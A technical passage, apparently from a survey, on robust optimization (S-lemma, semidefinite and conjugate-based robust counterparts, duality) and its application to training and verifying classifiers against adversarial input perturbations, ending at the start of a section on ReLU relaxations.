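With more than one quadratic constraint, the corresponding set lies in three or more dimensions and need not be convex, so the argument fails. The three-computer example in the opening section had three quadratic constraints, $s_i^2 = 1$, and a gap between the values 2 and 2.25.

### From a quadratic constraint to a matrix inequality

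Consider the constraint $\|Ax\|_2^2 \le 2b^\top x + c$ with data that depend on a vector $u$ in the unit ball:

$$(A, b, c) = (A_0, b_0, c_0) + \sum_{l=1}^{L} u_l\,(A_l, b_l, c_l), \qquad \|u\|_2 \le 1 .$$

Fix $x$ and collect what multiplies $u$. Let $s_l = 2b_l^\top x + c_l$ for $l = 0, \dots, L$, let $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and let $M$ be the matrix with columns $A_1x, \dots, A_Lx$. The plan is robust if

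$$s_0 + s^\top u - \|A_0x + Mu\|_2^2 \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad 1 - \|u\|_2^2 \ge 0 .$$

Both sides are quadratic in $u$, so the S-lemma replaces the condition by a single weight $\lambda \ge 0$ for which

$$s_0 - \lambda + s^\top u + \lambda\|u\|_2^2 - \|A_0x + Mu\|_2^2 \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } u .$$

A quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its matrix of coefficients is positive semidefinite. Here that matrix still contains products of the entries of $x$. The Schur complement, a rule for block matrices, removes them at the price of a larger matrix:

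$$\begin{pmatrix} s_0 - \lambda & \tfrac12 s^\top & (A_0x)^\top \\ \tfrac12 s & \lambda I & M^\top \\ A_0x & M & I \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 ,$$

where $\succeq 0$ means positive semidefinite. Every entry is linear in $x$ and $\lambda$, so the planner can choose both in one semidefinite program. Ben-Tal (2018), in the lectures *Robust Optimization*, states this as an exact reformulation.

As an example, require $(1+\tfrac12u_1)^2x_1^2 + (1+\tfrac12u_2)^2x_2^2 \le 4$ for every $u$ in the unit disc. At $x = (1,1)$, any weight $\lambda > \tfrac14$ proves that the left side is at most

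$$2 + \lambda + \frac{0.5}{\lambda - 0.25} .$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives an upper bound of 3.67, which is enough to prove the plan robust. The best $\lambda$, about 0.96, gives 3.66, the true maximum $(\sqrt2 + \tfrac12)^2$.

The S-lemma also handles some constraints that are matrix inequalities from the start. A truss with stiffness matrix $K$ and load $f$ has compliance at most $\tau$ exactly when the matrix with blocks $2\tau$, $f$ and $K$ is positive semidefinite. Suppose the load may be any $\bar f + \rho Bz$ with $\|z\|_2 \le 1$. Ben-Tal shows that the truss meets the limit for all these loads if and only if some $\lambda$ satisfies

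$$\begin{pmatrix} \lambda I & 0 & \rho B^\top \\ 0 & 2\tau - \lambda & \bar f^\top \\ \rho B & \bar f & K \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

Since $K$ is linear in the bar volumes, an engineer can optimize the volumes and $\lambda$ together to design a robust cantilever arm like the one in the previous section.

Bertsimas and colleagues report that the robust counterpart of a second-order cone constraint $\|Ax + b\|_2 \le c^\top x + d$ is also semidefinite when the left-hand data $(A, b)$ and the right-hand data $(c, d)$ vary in separate ellipsoids.

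### Convex in the data: the first hard cases

Boyd and Vandenberghe warn that worst-case approximation problems are tractable only for certain norms and uncertainty sets. In their example, the matrix is $A_0 + uA_1$, where $u$ is a single uncertain number with $-1 \le u \le 1$. The squared residual is convex in $u$, so its maximum is at an end of the interval, and two ordinary constraints cover the whole uncertainty set. With $k$ independent uncertain numbers, the uncertainty set is a box with $2^k$ corners, and the maximum can be at any of them.

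Nobody knows an efficient way around the corners in general, and an example from Ben-Tal makes the difficulty precise. Take the constraint $\|Cx - p\|_1 \le 1$ for all $p = Bz$ with $|z_i| \le 1$, where $B$ is a positive semidefinite matrix. To test the plan $x = 0$, one has to decide whether $\|Bz\|_1 \le 1$ over the whole box. The $\ell_1$ norm is itself a maximum over a box, so the quantity to compute is

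$$\max \{\, y^\top B z : |y_i| \le 1,\; |z_i| \le 1 \,\} .$$

Because $B$ is positive semidefinite, $2y^\top Bz \le y^\top By + z^\top Bz$, so setting $y = z$ does not change the maximum. The problem is then to maximize the convex function $y^\top By$ over a box. Splitting a network of computers to cut the most links is a problem of this kind, and it is NP-hard. Ben-Tal adds that even computing the maximum to within 4% is NP-hard. Checking a single given plan is therefore already hard, even without optimizing over plans.

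Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos (2002) note in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Quadratic and Conic-Quadratic Problems* that quadratic and second-order cone constraints usually have NP-hard robust counterparts when the uncertainty set is a box or an intersection of ellipsoids. For uncertain matrix inequalities, the problem can be NP-hard with a box or even a single ellipsoid. The truss problem remains tractable because its uncertain load enters the matrix in a special way. These hardness results apply to whole families of problems, so particular cases can still be easy, such as those whose uncertainty set has few corners.

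### Safe tractable approximations

When the exact counterpart is intractable, the planner can use a safe tractable approximation, which is a finite convex system in $x$ and some extra variables. Every $x$ that satisfies the system is robust, but the system may exclude some robust plans.

The "if" half of the S-lemma supplies one. Describe the uncertainty set by $K$ conditions $u^\top Q_k u \le 1$, and give each a weight $\lambda_k \ge 0$. If

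$$F(u) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\,(1 - u^\top Q_k u) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } u ,$$

then $F$ is nonnegative on the whole uncertainty set. The converse fails for $K > 1$, so such weights need not exist for every robust plan. Finding them is still a semidefinite program, and Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos use one such program in place of the NP-hard counterpart. The semidefinite bounds for neural networks in a later section rest on the same one-sided argument.

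To measure how much is lost, scale the uncertainty set around the nominal data by a factor $\rho$. An approximation has tightness factor $\vartheta \ge 1$ if it accepts, at size $\rho$, every plan that is robust at size $\vartheta\rho$. When the planner minimizes a cost, this gives

$$\text{opt}(\rho) \;\le\; \text{approx}(\rho) \;\le\; \text{opt}(\vartheta\rho) ,$$

where opt is the true robust optimum. For a convex quadratic constraint, Ben-Tal's lectures give a factor of at most $\pi/2$, about 1.57, for a box and at most $9.19\sqrt{\log K}$ for an intersection of $K$ ellipsoids. The latter exceeds 9 for ten ellipsoids, which promises little in practice, although it is a bound on the worst instance and a given problem may fare much better. Even a small $\vartheta$ does not bound the extra cost by itself. If no plan at all is robust at size $\vartheta\rho$, the right-hand side is infinite.

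The matrix cube theorem of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski bounds the factor for matrix inequalities with interval data,

$$A_0(x) + \sum_{l=1}^{L} u_l A_l(x) \succeq 0 \quad \text{for all } |u_l| \le \rho ,$$

in which all the matrices are symmetric and linear in $x$. The allowed vectors $u$ form a cube with $2^L$ corners. The approximation introduces a matrix $X_l$ for each uncertain number and requires

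$$X_l \succeq A_l(x), \qquad X_l \succeq -A_l(x), \qquad A_0(x) \succeq \rho \sum_{l=1}^{L} X_l ,$$

where $P \succeq Q$ means that $P - Q$ is positive semidefinite. These $2L+1$ conditions are safe because $\rho X_l$ dominates $-u_lA_l(x)$ for every allowed $u_l$. The theorem guarantees a tightness factor of at most $\pi\sqrt{\mu}/2$, where $\mu$ is the largest rank among $A_1(x), \dots, A_L(x)$. The number of uncertain coefficients does not matter, and neither does the size of the matrices or the rank of $A_0(x)$. The guarantee does require that the numbers $u_l$ vary independently in their intervals.

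Ben-Tal's lectures give a sharper factor, $\pi/2$, when each perturbation matrix has the form $pq^\top + qp^\top$ with one of the two vectors independent of $x$. A symmetric matrix whose entries each vary in an interval of their own is of this type. A small case shows the loss. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 + u_1 & u_2 \\ u_2 & 1 - u_1 \end{pmatrix}$$

is positive semidefinite as long as $u_1^2 + u_2^2 \le 1$, so it is robust for $\rho$ up to 0.71. The approximation proves this only up to $\rho = 0.5$. The ratio of the two is 1.41, within the promised 1.57.

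### Concave in the data: the Fenchel recipe

If a constraint $f(a, x) \le 0$ is concave in $a$, its inner problem is convex, and duality is exact under mild conditions even when $f$ is not linear or quadratic. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and Vial (2012), in *Deriving robust counterparts of nonlinear uncertain inequalities*, turned this fact into a general recipe, and a journal version followed in 2015. As in the linear case, let $a = \bar a + Fz$, with $z$ in a set $Z$. The recipe needs two functions of a vector $v$:

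$$\delta^*(v \mid Z) = \max_{z \in Z} v^\top z, \qquad f_*(v, x) = \inf_a \{\, v^\top a - f(a,x) \,\} .$$

The support function $\delta^*$ depends only on the uncertainty set. The partial concave conjugate $f_*$ depends only on the constraint, and "partial" means that $x$ stays fixed. The plan $x$ is robust if and only if some $v$ satisfies

$$\bar a^\top v + \delta^*(F^\top v \mid Z) - f_*(v, x) \le 0 .$$

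The definition of $f_*$ implies $f(a,x) \le v^\top a - f_*(v,x)$ for every $a$. Each $v$ therefore gives an affine upper bound on $f$ with slope $v$ in $a$, and the left side of the counterpart is the maximum of this bound over the uncertainty set. For any $v$, this maximum is at least the worst-case value of $f$. When $f$ is concave in $a$, some $v$ gives a bound that equals $f$ at the worst-case $a$ and also reaches its maximum over the set there, so the best $v$ gives the exact worst-case value.

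The theorem assumes that $Z$ is convex, closed and bounded, with zero in its relative interior (its interior within the smallest flat space that contains it). For every $x$, the nominal $\bar a$ must lie in the relative interior of the region where $f(\cdot, x)$ is finite. The equivalence holds whether or not $f$ is convex in $x$. If $f$ is convex in $x$, the counterpart is convex in $x$ and $v$ together, and a solver can handle it.

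For a worked example, take

$$x_1\sqrt{a_1} + x_2\sqrt{a_2} \le b, \qquad x \ge 0,$$

with nominal values $\bar a = (4,4)$ and deviations that satisfy $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2.25$. The support function is $2.25\max(|v_1|, |v_2|)$. For the conjugate, minimize $v_ia_i - x_i\sqrt{a_i}$ over $a_i$; the minimum is $-x_i^2/(4v_i)$ for $v_i > 0$. The counterpart is

$$4v_1 + 4v_2 + 2.25\max(v_1, v_2) + \frac{x_1^2}{4v_1} + \frac{x_2^2}{4v_2} \le b, \qquad v > 0 ,$$

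which a second-order cone program can express. At $x = (2,1)$ the nominal left side of the constraint is 6. A planner who simply linearizes the square roots at the nominal data uses $v = (0.5, 0.25)$ and obtains a bound of 7.125. The best choice, $v = (0.4, 0.25)$, gives 7. The true worst case is also 7, at $a = (6.25, 4)$. With a limit of $b = 7.1$, the linearized model would reject this robust plan.

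Because the two calculations are separate, a planner can change the uncertainty set without touching $f_*$, or change the constraint without touching $\delta^*$. For a linear constraint $a^\top x \le b$, the conjugate forces $v = x$, and the recipe reduces to the table in the previous section. It also extends that table to sets described by several convex inequalities $h_k(z) \le 0$. Gorissen and colleagues give the counterpart

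$$\bar a^\top x + \sum_k \lambda_k\, h_k^*\!\left(\frac{w^k}{\lambda_k}\right) \le b, \qquad \sum_k w^k = F^\top x, \qquad \lambda \ge 0 ,$$

where $h_k^*(s) = \sup_z \{s^\top z - h_k(z)\}$ is the ordinary convex conjugate. The planner splits the vector $F^\top x$ among the inequalities, just as the budget set required a split between the box and the budget.

Robustness can make a problem easier by turning a nonconvex constraint into a convex one. Ben-Tal considers constraints $\sum_i a_i f_i(x) \le b$ in which the functions $f_i$ are convex and nonnegative but some nominal coefficients are negative. For example, the constraint $-0.5x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 1$ is not convex. If each coefficient may deviate by up to 1, the robust version is $0.5x_1^2 + 2x_2^2 \le 1$, which is convex.

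### A set for data that must stay positive

Prices, power demand and production costs are positive, but a large ellipsoid around their nominal values also contains negative values. Tanaka, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* that this can make a robust model infeasible. Suppose $a^\top x \ge b$ must hold for every $a$ in the ellipsoid, with $b > 0$ and $x \ge 0$. If the ellipsoid contains the origin in its interior, it also contains a vector with only negative entries, for which no $x$ is feasible.

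They replace the ellipsoid by a set in which $a_i = \bar a_i z_i$ and the function $g(t) = t - \ln t - 1$ measures how far each multiplier $z_i$ is from 1:

$$g(z_i) \le y_i \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad \|Hy\| \le \tau .$$

The matrix $H$ determines the shape of the set, and $\tau$ determines its size. Since $g$ grows without limit as $t$ approaches zero, the data stay positive for every $\tau$. For a single parameter with $H = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the data can range from about 30% to 236% of the nominal value. A symmetric interval with the same upper end would extend down to $-36\%$.

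Only the support function changes in the recipe. The conjugate of $g$ is $-\ln(1-s)$ for $s < 1$. With $H$ equal to the identity and one weight $\lambda_i > 0$ per parameter, the counterpart of $a^\top x \le b$ is

$$\tau\|\lambda\|_* - \sum_i \lambda_i \ln\!\left(1 - \frac{\bar a_i x_i}{\lambda_i}\right) \le b, \qquad \lambda_i > \bar a_i x_i ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. The constraint is convex in $x$ and $\lambda$, but the logarithm takes it outside linear and second-order cone programming. Tanaka and colleagues also bound the probability that a robust plan stays feasible when the parameters are independent and lognormal, and they test the set on planning problems for solar panels with batteries.

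### Primal worst equals dual best

So far the dual variables have belonged to the inner problem, in which the plan is fixed. One can also take the dual of the whole planning problem. Let the problem be to minimize $f(x)$ subject to $g_i(x, u_i) \le 0$ for all $u_i \in U_i$. If the data were known, its dual would be an ordinary maximization over weights $\lambda \ge 0$. Beck and Ben-Tal (2009), in *Duality in robust optimization*, studied what happens when the dual may choose the data as well:

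$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0,\; u_i \in U_i} \; \min_x \Big[ f(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(x, u_i) \Big] .$$

This is the optimistic dual, because it uses the data most favourable to its objective, while the primal uses the worst data. Beck and Ben-Tal's result is that the two problems have the same optimal value, which they summarize as "primal worst equals dual best". The equality holds if $f$ and each $g_i$ are convex in $x$, each $g_i$ is concave in $u_i$, each constraint has its own closed, bounded and convex set $U_i$, and some plan satisfies all the robust constraints strictly.

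The inequality half of the result needs almost none of these assumptions. For any fixed data, the dual value is at most the optimal cost for those data, which is at most the robust cost. *Characterizations of robust and stable duality for linearly perturbed uncertain optimization problems* (Dinh, Goberna and colleagues, 2018) states this inequality without any convexity assumption. For equality, Slater's condition first ensures that the robust problem and its own dual have the same value. In that dual, the maximum over $u$ is inside the minimum over $x$, and convexity in $x$ and concavity in $u$ then allow the two to be swapped.

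The equality can fail when the constraints do not have separate uncertainty sets. The previous section's pair of constraints, whose two uncertain coefficients always sum to 2, gives an example if we minimize $x_1 + x_2$ over $x \ge 0$ instead of fixing it at 1. For every allowed pair of coefficients the optimal value is 1, so the best dual value is also 1, but the robust optimum is $\tfrac43$, attained at $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23)$. If the coefficients can be chosen separately in the dual, both can be $\tfrac12$, and the best dual value rises to $\tfrac43$ as well.

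The optimistic dual is awkward to solve as written because it multiplies the variables $\lambda_i$ and $u_i$. For $\lambda_i > 0$, substituting $w_i = \lambda_iu_i$ turns the objective into a concave function of $\lambda$ and $w$. *A Unified Theory of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) builds a general theory on an extended form of the principle and shows that both the worst-case primal and the nonconvex dual have finite convex reformulations. It also covers distributionally robust problems, in which the adversary chooses a probability distribution, rather than a single data value, from a given set.

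## 2002 to 2015: linear classifiers with perturbed inputs

A linear classifier assigns an input $x$ to class $+1$ if the score $w^\top x + b$ is positive and to class $-1$ if it is negative. The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are the decision variables in training. The input multiplies the weights, just as the uncertain coefficients in a robust linear constraint multiply the decision variables. In the early 2000s, researchers began to use this correspondence to train classifiers on uncertain data.

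### The worst perturbation of a linear score

Let $y$ be the true label, either $+1$ or $-1$. The signed score $y(w^\top x + b)$ is positive when the prediction is right, so it is the margin of the opening section with its sign reversed. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss

$$\max\{0,\; 1 - y(w^\top x + b)\} ,$$

which falls to zero once the signed score reaches 1, usually together with a penalty on the size of $w$.

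Suppose that each feature of the input may change by at most $\varepsilon$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the signed score by $\sum_j y w_j \delta_j$. The features vary independently, so the worst choice is $\delta_j = -\varepsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w_j)$, and feature $j$ then lowers the signed score by $\varepsilon|w_j|$. Adding these losses gives

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\big(w^\top(x+\delta) + b\big) = y(w^\top x + b) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

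For perturbations with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$ in any other norm, the definition of the dual norm gives the same formula with $\|w\|_*$ in place of $\|w\|_1$. The hinge loss never rises when the signed score does, so its worst value is

$$\max\{0,\; 1 - y(w^\top x + b) + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\} .$$

This is a convex function of $w$ and $b$.

Take the input $x = (1,1)$ with label $+1$, and let $b = 0$. The weights $(3,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ both give a score of 2 and a hinge loss of zero. If each feature can move by up to 0.4, the worst input for the weights $(3,-1)$ is $(0.6, 1.4)$, where the score is $2 - 0.4\cdot 4 = 0.4$ and the loss is 0.6. For the weights $(1,1)$, the worst score is $2 - 0.4 \cdot 2 = 1.2$, and the loss stays at zero.

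The formula also certifies a trained classifier exactly. An input is robust if and only if its signed score exceeds $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, so the certified accuracy of a linear classifier equals its true robust accuracy.

### Spheres, boxes and ellipsoids around the data

The original support vector machine minimizes $\|w\|_2$ while keeping every signed score at 1 or more, which is possible only if some hyperplane separates the two classes. *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems* (El Ghaoui, 2002) interprets it as a robust classifier. If each data point is surrounded by a sphere of radius $\rho$, a hyperplane keeps all the spheres on their correct sides if every signed score is at least $\rho\|w\|_2$. When the smallest signed score is 1, the largest such radius is $1/\|w\|_2$, so minimizing the norm maximizes the radius. With cubes instead of spheres, training minimizes $\|w\|_1$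 and becomes a linear program.

Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, gave each data point an ellipsoid of its own, so that a point with missing or poorly measured features could have a larger one. If the point has mean $\bar x_i$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$, its worst-case hinge loss is

$$\max\{0,\; 1 - y_i(w^\top \bar x_i + b) + \gamma_i\|\Sigma_i^{1/2}w\|_2\} ,$$

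and training is a second-order cone program. The factor $\gamma_i$ depends on how reliable the classification has to be. For a probability of 95% it is 1.64 if the point follows a normal distribution, and 4.36 if only its mean and covariance are known.

An uncertainty set can also describe a class rather than a single point. In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002) assume the mean and covariance of each class are known and minimize the worst-case misclassification probability over all distributions with those values. The method finds the hyperplane that separates the largest ellipsoids around the two class means. In tests El Ghaoui reports, the linear version guaranteed 84.4% accuracy on a breast cancer dataset and reached 97.2% on test data. The guarantee depends on means and covariances that had to be estimated. Bertsimas and colleagues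 describe related work on data known only to within intervals, which led to convex training problems for several loss functions, including the logistic loss.

### One budget for the sample or one for each point

All these methods change the training objective by a norm of the weights. Practitioners had long added such a norm to the training loss for another reason, to stop a classifier from fitting accidents of the training data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, found an uncertainty set for which this regularization and robust training are the same problem. The set limits the total perturbation of all $m$ training points:

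$$\|\delta_1\| + \dots + \|\delta_m\| \le c .$$

If no hyperplane classifies all the training points correctly, then for every $w$ and $b$

$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\| \le c} \; \sum_{i=1}^m \max\{0,\, 1 - y_i(w^\top(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\} = c\|w\|_* + \sum_{i=1}^m \max\{0,\, 1 - y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\} .$$

The left side cannot be larger because a perturbation of size $\|\delta_i\|$ raises the hinge loss of point $i$ by at most $\|\delta_i\|\,\|w\|_*$, so the total increase is at most $c\|w\|_*$. The adversary can reach this bound by using the whole budget on one misclassified point, whose hinge loss is already positive and therefore rises by the full $c\|w\|_*$.

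Robust training gives a different problem if each point has its own budget, $\|\delta_i\| \le c$. The maximum then splits into one maximum per point, and the norm appears inside every hinge:

$$\sum_{i=1}^m \max\{0,\; 1 - y_i(w^\top x_i+b) + c\|w\|_*\} .$$

The table compares the two for four training points, with weights and a budget for which $c\|w\|_* = 1$.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Total loss |
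|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed score | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | |
| Hinge loss without perturbation | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Worst case, one budget $c$ for the sample | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Worst case, a budget $c$ for each point | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

With separate budgets, the loss increases by $c\|w\|_*$ only for points 3 and 4, because points 1 and 2 are far enough from the boundary that the perturbation doesn't change their loss. A norm penalty that bounds the loss under separate budgets for any data would need the coefficient $mc$, which would raise the total here to 6.5.

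The equality also depends on the misclassified point. If the sample contained only points 1 and 2, the adversary could not raise the loss above zero, but the penalized loss would be 1. So for separable data, the penalized loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This limitation matters for support vector machines with kernels, which are linear classifiers in a space of transformed features. With the popular Gaussian kernel, the training data are always separable in that space, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

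They draw practical advice from the equivalence. A Euclidean penalty corresponds to noise of equal size in every direction, so a different norm is better when the noise is known to be larger in some features. The size of the noise can also determine the coefficient. The worst-case loss is linear in $c$, so if the total perturbation is random, the coefficient that minimizes the expected worst-case loss is the mean of the total perturbation.

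The result is less useful against an attacker who can alter every input. With 1,000 training points, a total budget of $c$ allows an average change of only $c/1000$ per point. The neural network defenses in later sections allow a change of size $\varepsilon$ to each input separately, so their guarantees correspond to the norm inside the loss rather than to ordinary regularization.

### Deleting features

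A spam filter that relies on a few telling words fails when spammers stop using them, and an image classifier can fail when the pixels it relies on are dead in the camera. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) trains linear classifiers against an adversary who sets $K$ features of each input to zero and can choose different features for different inputs. This method is the clearest example of linear programming duality, because finding the worst perturbation now requires choosing among features.

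Feature $j$ of input $i$ contributes $y_iw_jx_{ij}$ to the signed score. (The offset $b$ is the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1 and that the adversary may not delete.) Let $\alpha_{ij} = 1$ if the adversary deletes the feature and $\alpha_{ij} = 0$ otherwise. The deletions reduce the signed score by

$$s_i = \max\Big\{ \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, y_iw_jx_{ij} \;:\; \alpha_{ij} \in \{0,1\},\; \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = K \Big\} ,$$

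the sum of the $K$ largest contributions.

Linear programming duality does not apply directly to variables restricted to 0 or 1, so Globerson and Roweis first allow fractional deletions, $0 \le \alpha_{ij} \le 1$. This relaxation is exact because the linear objective has a maximum at a vertex of the feasible set, where every entry is 0 or 1.

The relaxed problem still multiplies $\alpha_{ij}$ by $w_j$, which is awkward once the weights are variables too. Its dual removes the product:

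$$s_i = \min\Big\{ Kz_i + \sum_j v_{ij} \;:\; z_i + v_{ij} \ge y_iw_jx_{ij},\; v_{ij} \ge 0 \Big\} .$$

The weights now appear only on the right-hand side of linear inequalities. Training makes the loss small, so the inner "min" can be dropped as in the polyhedral derivation for robust constraints. The result is a single quadratic program:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{w,t,z,v}\;\; & \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2 + C\sum_i \max\{0,\; 1 - y_iw^\top x_i + t_i\} \\
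\text{subject to}\;\; & t_i \ge Kz_i + \sum_j v_{ij}, \quad z_i + v_{ij} \ge y_iw_jx_{ij}, \quad v_{ij} \ge 0 ,
\end{aligned}$$

where $C$ sets the weight of the loss relative to the penalty.

For example, suppose four features contribute 3, 2, 0.5 and −1, and $K = 2$. The signed score is 4.5. Deleting the first two features reduces it by 5, to −0.5, so the worst hinge loss is 1.5. In the dual, $z = 2$ and $v = (1,0,0,0)$ give $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, which proves that no other pair does more damage. Because $\sum_j\alpha_{ij} = K$, the adversary must delete exactly $K$ features. With $K = 4$, it would have to delete the last feature too, even though that helps the classifier. Adding the condition $z_i \ge 0$ to the dual would allow fewer deletions.

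For $n$ inputs with $d$ features, the program has on the order of $nd$ variables, compared with about $n + d$ for an ordinary support vector machine. Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible when $n$ and $d$ are around 1,000.

Globerson and Roweis also considered an adversary who must delete the same $K$ features from every input. This adversary is weaker, but training against it is harder. When the adversary can choose different deletions for each input, it maximizes each hinge loss by maximizing the linear expression inside that loss. When the deletions are shared, it must maximize a sum of hinge losses, which is convex rather than linear in $\alpha$, and they had no efficient alternative to listing every possible set of features. There are more than 43 billion such sets for 10 deletions among 57 features.

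Their main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. They chose 12 pairs of digits that a support vector machine found hard to tell apart, trained on 50 intact images per digit, and then deleted between 0 and 150 pixels from the test images. Over 20 random samples, the robust classifier's error rose less than the support vector machine's as more pixels were deleted. On a public spam dataset with 57 terms, the robust classifier did better even when no terms were missing. On email from one author's mailbox, it did better for up to 20 deleted terms. Beyond that, neither classifier did better than always guessing the more common class.

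These tests deleted pixels at random, so they do not measure performance against the worst-case deletions for which the method has a guarantee. $K$ was tuned on separate images with the same number of deletions as the test images, and the best value was smaller than the number of deleted pixels. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing, it was 25. The small training sets probably also favoured the robust method, since the ordinary classifier could easily overfit them.

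### The norm inside the loss

The $\ell_1$ term also arose separately in research on neural networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used linear classifiers to explain why imperceptible changes to an image can alter its classification. If $n$ weights have average absolute value $a$, the worst perturbation shifts the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1 = \varepsilon a n$. The shift grows with the number of pixels, although no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The paper's logistic regression model for distinguishing the digits 3 and 7 misclassified 1.6% of unperturbed images. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, on a scale where pixels range from 0 to 1, the worst perturbation raised its error rate to 99%.

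Logistic regression minimizes $\zeta(-y(w^\top x+b))$, where $\zeta(t) = \log(1+e^t)$. Since $\zeta$ is increasing, the worst-case loss is

$$\zeta\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x+b)\big) .$$

(The formula printed in the paper also multiplies $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ by $y$, which is correct only for $y = 1$.) Goodfellow and colleagues remark that this resembles $\ell_1$ regularization, but with the norm inside the loss instead of added to it. The difference is large for inputs that the model classifies with confidence. At a signed score of 10, with $\varepsilon\|w\|_1 = 1$, the worst perturbation raises the loss from about 0.00005 to 0.00012, whereas an added penalty would raise it by 1. This is consistent with the equivalence that Xu and colleagues proved, because their adversary shares one budget across the sample, while Goodfellow's can perturb every input by the full $\varepsilon$.

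With more than two classes, each wrong class $j$ has its own worst perturbation. This perturbation raises the class's margin over the right class $y$ by exactly $\varepsilon\|w_j - w_y\|_1$, where $w_j$ and $w_y$ are the two classes' weight vectors. A single perturbation usually cannot be the worst for every class at once, so a loss that combines these worst cases may overstate the true worst-case loss.

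The exact formulas in this section rely on two properties of a linear classifier. First, the score is linear in the input, so the worst perturbation is at a known point, such as the corner of the box given by the signs of the weights. Second, the score is linear in the weights, so the loss for each fixed perturbation is convex in the weights, and the worst-case loss is convex too because it is a maximum of convex functions. A hidden layer removes both properties. In the two-unit network of the opening section, for example, the worst input lies inside the interval rather than at an end. The weights of successive layers also multiply each other, so the training loss is in general not convex in the weights, even without a perturbation.

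## 2017 and 2018: training against the dual of a linear relaxation

### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU unit is in its active phase when its input is positive and in its inactive phase when its input is negative. If no perturbation in the ball changes the phase of any unit, the network is linear on the ball and the dual-norm formula for linear classifiers gives the exact worst case, but usually some units do change phase.

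A network with two inputs and two hidden units will serve as an example throughout:

$$z_1 = \max(\tilde x_1 + \tilde x_2, 0), \qquad z_2 = \max(\tilde x_1 - \tilde x_2, 0), \qquad m = z_1 + z_2 - 2.7 .$$

The clean input is $x = (0,0)$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, so each coordinate ranges over $[-1,1]$. The two units have four combinations of phases, and fixing a combination turns the inner problem into a linear program. With both units active, the margin is $2\tilde x_1 - 2.7$, which is at most $-0.7$. With only one active, it is $\tilde x_1 + \tilde x_2 - 2.7$ or $\tilde x_1 - \tilde x_2 - 2.7$, again at most $-0.7$. With neither active, it is $-2.7$. The worst margin is therefore $-0.7$, and the input is robust.

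For $n$ hidden units, this method can require $2^n$ linear programs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that it is practical only for very small networks. The paper's solver extends the simplex method to ReLUs. It temporarily lets a unit's input and output violate the ReLU constraint, repairs these violations one by one, and splits a unit into two cases only when necessary. Earlier tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. The new solver proved properties of 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs, but even a small image classifier has thousands.

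Katz and colleagues also argued that verification is NP-complete. Their problem is to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear inequalities produces an output that satisfies others. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can then test the clause "$p$ or not $q$ or $r$":

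$$1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - p - (1-q) - r\big)$$

is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. For $n$ clauses, the sum of these expressions is $n$ exactly when every clause holds.

The inputs of a network can also be fractions, however, and the units that Katz and colleagues added to exclude fractions did not work. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, point out that these units accept every value between 0 and 1. Their replacement uses two ReLUs to compute $|p - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and negative in between. If we add this quantity to the sum for every variable, the largest output over the box $[0,1]^d$ is $n$ exactly when the clauses can all hold together. Anyone who could quickly maximize the output of a network with one hidden layer over a box could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT. (Katz and colleagues repaired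 their own proof in a slightly different way.)

A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and every "yes" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues offered the input as evidence but did not show that it can always be written with few digits. Sälzer and Lange use the list of active units instead, since a single linear program can check it. Verification therefore takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded, however many inputs the network has.

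An integer program can also express the choice of phases. For a unit whose input $\hat z$ lies between known limits $\ell < 0 < u$, introduce a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, and require

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le ua, \qquad z \le \hat z - \ell(1-a) .$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $z = \hat z$, and $a = 0$ forces $z = 0$. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) applies this approach to networks that several research groups had shared. Solvers can rule out many combinations early, but their running time is still exponential in the worst case.

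### The triangle relaxation

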